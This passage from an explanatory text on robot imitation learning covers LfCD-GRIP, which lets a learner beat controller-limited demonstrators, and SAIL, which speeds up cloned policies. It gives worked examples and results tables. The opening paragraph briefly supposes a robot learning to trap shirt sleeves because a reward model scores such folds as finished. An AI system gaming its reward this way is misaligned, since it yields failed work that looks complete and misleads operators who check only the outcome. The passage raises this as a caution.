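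A reversed video only roughly imitates failure. A robot folding a shirt may trap a sleeve inside and still leave a neat rectangle, an error that no reversed recording of a good fold contains. A reward model could then score the bad fold as finished, and a robot trained to maximise that score would learn to trap sleeves, which is another example of overoptimisation. An operator who inspects only the final picture might also miss the error.

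Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, point out that a reward model trained on demonstrations may score a state poorly just because no demonstrator went there. A robot that practises using these scores will avoid the routes on which it could outperform its teacher. The researchers propose a remedy for teachers who know how to do the job but have to use poor controls.

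### When the controls hold the teacher back

A robot arm can move in several directions at once, but a person steering it with a game controller may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, first sideways, then forwards, then down. Even a competent person's recordings will then show slow movement along a path with unnecessary corners. Behavioural cloning and methods that match the recorded movements both reproduce those corners.

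Li and colleagues use only the sequence of states in the recordings and ignore the actions. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, trains a network f to estimate how close each state is to the goal. If a demonstration reaches the goal n steps after some state, the target for that state is

f = δⁿ

where δ is a number slightly below 1. The goal itself has the value 1, and earlier states have lower values. The reward for a move is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one.

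The earlier method that LfCD-GRIP builds on sets the target to zero for every state the learner visits during practice. This stops the network from assigning unfounded high values to unfamiliar states, but it also discourages shortcuts. LfCD-GRIP treats some of those states differently.

1. Train the network on the demonstrations, then let the robot practise.
2. Run the network several times on each state the robot visited, with a random part of the network switched off each time. If the answers vary no more than they do for the demonstrated states, trust the estimate.
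3. Find stretches of the robot's own path that begin and end in trusted states. Fill in the values between them by assuming steady progress.
4. Keep the target at zero for all remaining states.
5. Retrain the network on these targets, use it to reward the robot's practice, and repeat.

The delivery task shows what step 3 does. Take δ = 0.9. On the usual route, the first block is three moves from the door, so its value is 0.9³, or 0.729. The next two blocks have values of 0.81 and 0.9. Suppose the learner tries the lane, which leads from the first block to the door in two moves. Both ends are in the recordings, so the method treats them as reliable. The lane is halfway between a point three moves from the door and the door itself, so its value becomes 0.9 to the power of 1.5, or 0.854.

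| From the first block to the door | Value of the lane | Discounted reward, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, three moves | – | 0.243 |
| Lane, earlier method | 0 | 0.171 |
| Lane, LfCD-GRIP | 0.854 | 0.256 |

The lane looks worse than the usual route under the earlier method but better with the filled-in value. Without discounting, all three rows would add up to 0.271, because the rewards along any route sum to the value of its end minus the value of its start. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the discount factor.

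Filled-in values can mislead the learner while the network is still poor, so the program at first replaces most of them with zero and relies on them more as training goes on. Without this precaution, a simulated arm that had to pick up an object became overconfident and never learned to finish the task.

In the clearest test, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically across a grid and needed 32 steps. The learner, which could also move diagonally, averaged 25.2 steps, close to the best possible 24, while every rival method needed more than 32. The learner chose a better route, but one the demonstrator could not have taken. The result also depended on the settings, since pretraining the network for ten rounds instead of two raised the average to 33.5 steps, worse than the demonstrator's 32.

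In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the learner needed 103 steps on average and the demonstrator 264. Most of this speedup comes from letting the learner accelerate harder and rewarding it for progress, since the earlier method, which didn't fill in values, already needed only 113 steps. Accelerating harder was not enough by itself, because a rival method that always accelerated beyond the demonstrator's limit reached the goal in only 51% of attempts.

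Li and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm that had to pick up a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved one axis at a time. The robot practised in the simulator too, and the researchers then transferred its policy to the real arm. It finished in 12 seconds, while the cloned policy took 100. The paper describes this as ten times faster, but 100 divided by 12 is about eight. The comparison is with the clone rather than a person, although the clone moved much as its teachers did.

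The task was also simple. The cube started in one of three fixed positions, the gripper always pointed down, and the program received the cube's position directly instead of finding it in a camera image. The method needs a task with a definite end, so it would not suit ongoing work such as keeping a kitchen tidy.

LfCD-GRIP assumes that the demonstrator pursues the right goal and does as well as the controls allow, so it treats an untried route as one that the controls prevented. It would therefore value the lane at 0.854 even if the driver was avoiding the school. The assumption is usually safe for an arm above an empty table, but it would be much less safe near a person's face, where a demonstrator may deliberately take a longer route.

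### Running a copied skill faster

A robot can also work faster than its teacher without inferring an objective. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SAIL* that people steer robots slowly, so cloned policies are slow too. An engineer can play back a cloned policy's movements at several times the original speed, but the arm then lags behind its targets. As a result, the policy receives positions and images unlike those in the recorded demonstrations, and its errors compound.

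SAIL (Speed Adaptation for Imitation Learning) deals with this in four ways. It speeds up a policy that plans a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it, and then plans again.

- *What the policy learns.* A recording contains the positions the operator asked for and the positions the arm actually reached. Clones usually learn the first, which works only if the arm lags just as it did during the recording. SAIL learns the positions that the arm reached, and uses a stiffer controller to follow them closely.
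- *How plans join up.* Two successive plans may disagree, which makes the arm jerk. SAIL steers each new plan towards the unfinished part of the last one, but only while the arm is close to where it should be. If the arm has strayed, the old plan is a poor guide and the program ignores it.
- *When to slow down.* The program slows the arm for intricate movements, or when the gripper is about to open or close, and speeds it up otherwise.
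- *How to cover delays.* The arm continues with its old plan while the computer works out the next one. This sets a limit on speed, because the arm must not run out of planned movements. If planning takes 0.2 seconds and ten movements are in hand, each must last longer than 0.02 seconds.

In all of this, the robot follows roughly the path it would have followed anyway, like the fast van on the driver's usual route, rather than looking for a better way to do the job.

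In simulation, SAIL lifted an object almost four times as fast as in the demonstrations and succeeded every time. On a task that requires precise placement, it was only 1.18 times as fast. Arachchige and colleagues also tested SAIL on seven tasks with real robots, with ten attempts at each, and compared it with a clone that they simply ran faster. The demonstration times in the table are calculated from the reported speed-ups, and the last column divides SAIL's time by its success rate.

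| Task | Demonstration (seconds) | SAIL, successful attempts (seconds) | Success: fast clone, SAIL | SAIL, seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 25.9 | 14.7 | 10%, 40% | 36.8 |
| Wiping a board | 34.0 | 10.4 | 90%, 70% | 14.9 |
| Baking | 36.6 | 14.4 | 90%, 100% | 14.4 |
| Folding cloth | 30.4 | 13.7 | 10%, 30% | 45.6 |
| Plating fruit | 22.8 | 8.5 | 60%, 80% | 10.7 |
| Packing chicken | 21.6 | 9.4 | 40%, 90% | 10.4 |
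| Serving with two arms | 17.2 | 7.2 | 40%, 70% | 10.3 |

When SAIL succeeded, it was faster than the demonstrations in every task, by a factor of up to 3.3. The last column is a fairer test of how much work gets done, though it assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and need no clearing up. In five of the seven tasks, SAIL still gets more done than a demonstrator who always succeeds, but it is slower at stacking cups and folding cloth. With ten attempts per task, the individual success rates are very uncertain. The difference in wiping, for example, could easily be due to chance.

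The researchers suspect that SAIL did worse at wiping because its stiff controller could not adapt to pressing on a surface at high speed. Fast movement also changes how objects behave, which the four remedies don't address. In one simulated task, an arm moving a can at high speed sometimes threw it out of reach. The demonstrators had moved too slowly for that to happen, so their recordings didn't show how to prevent it.
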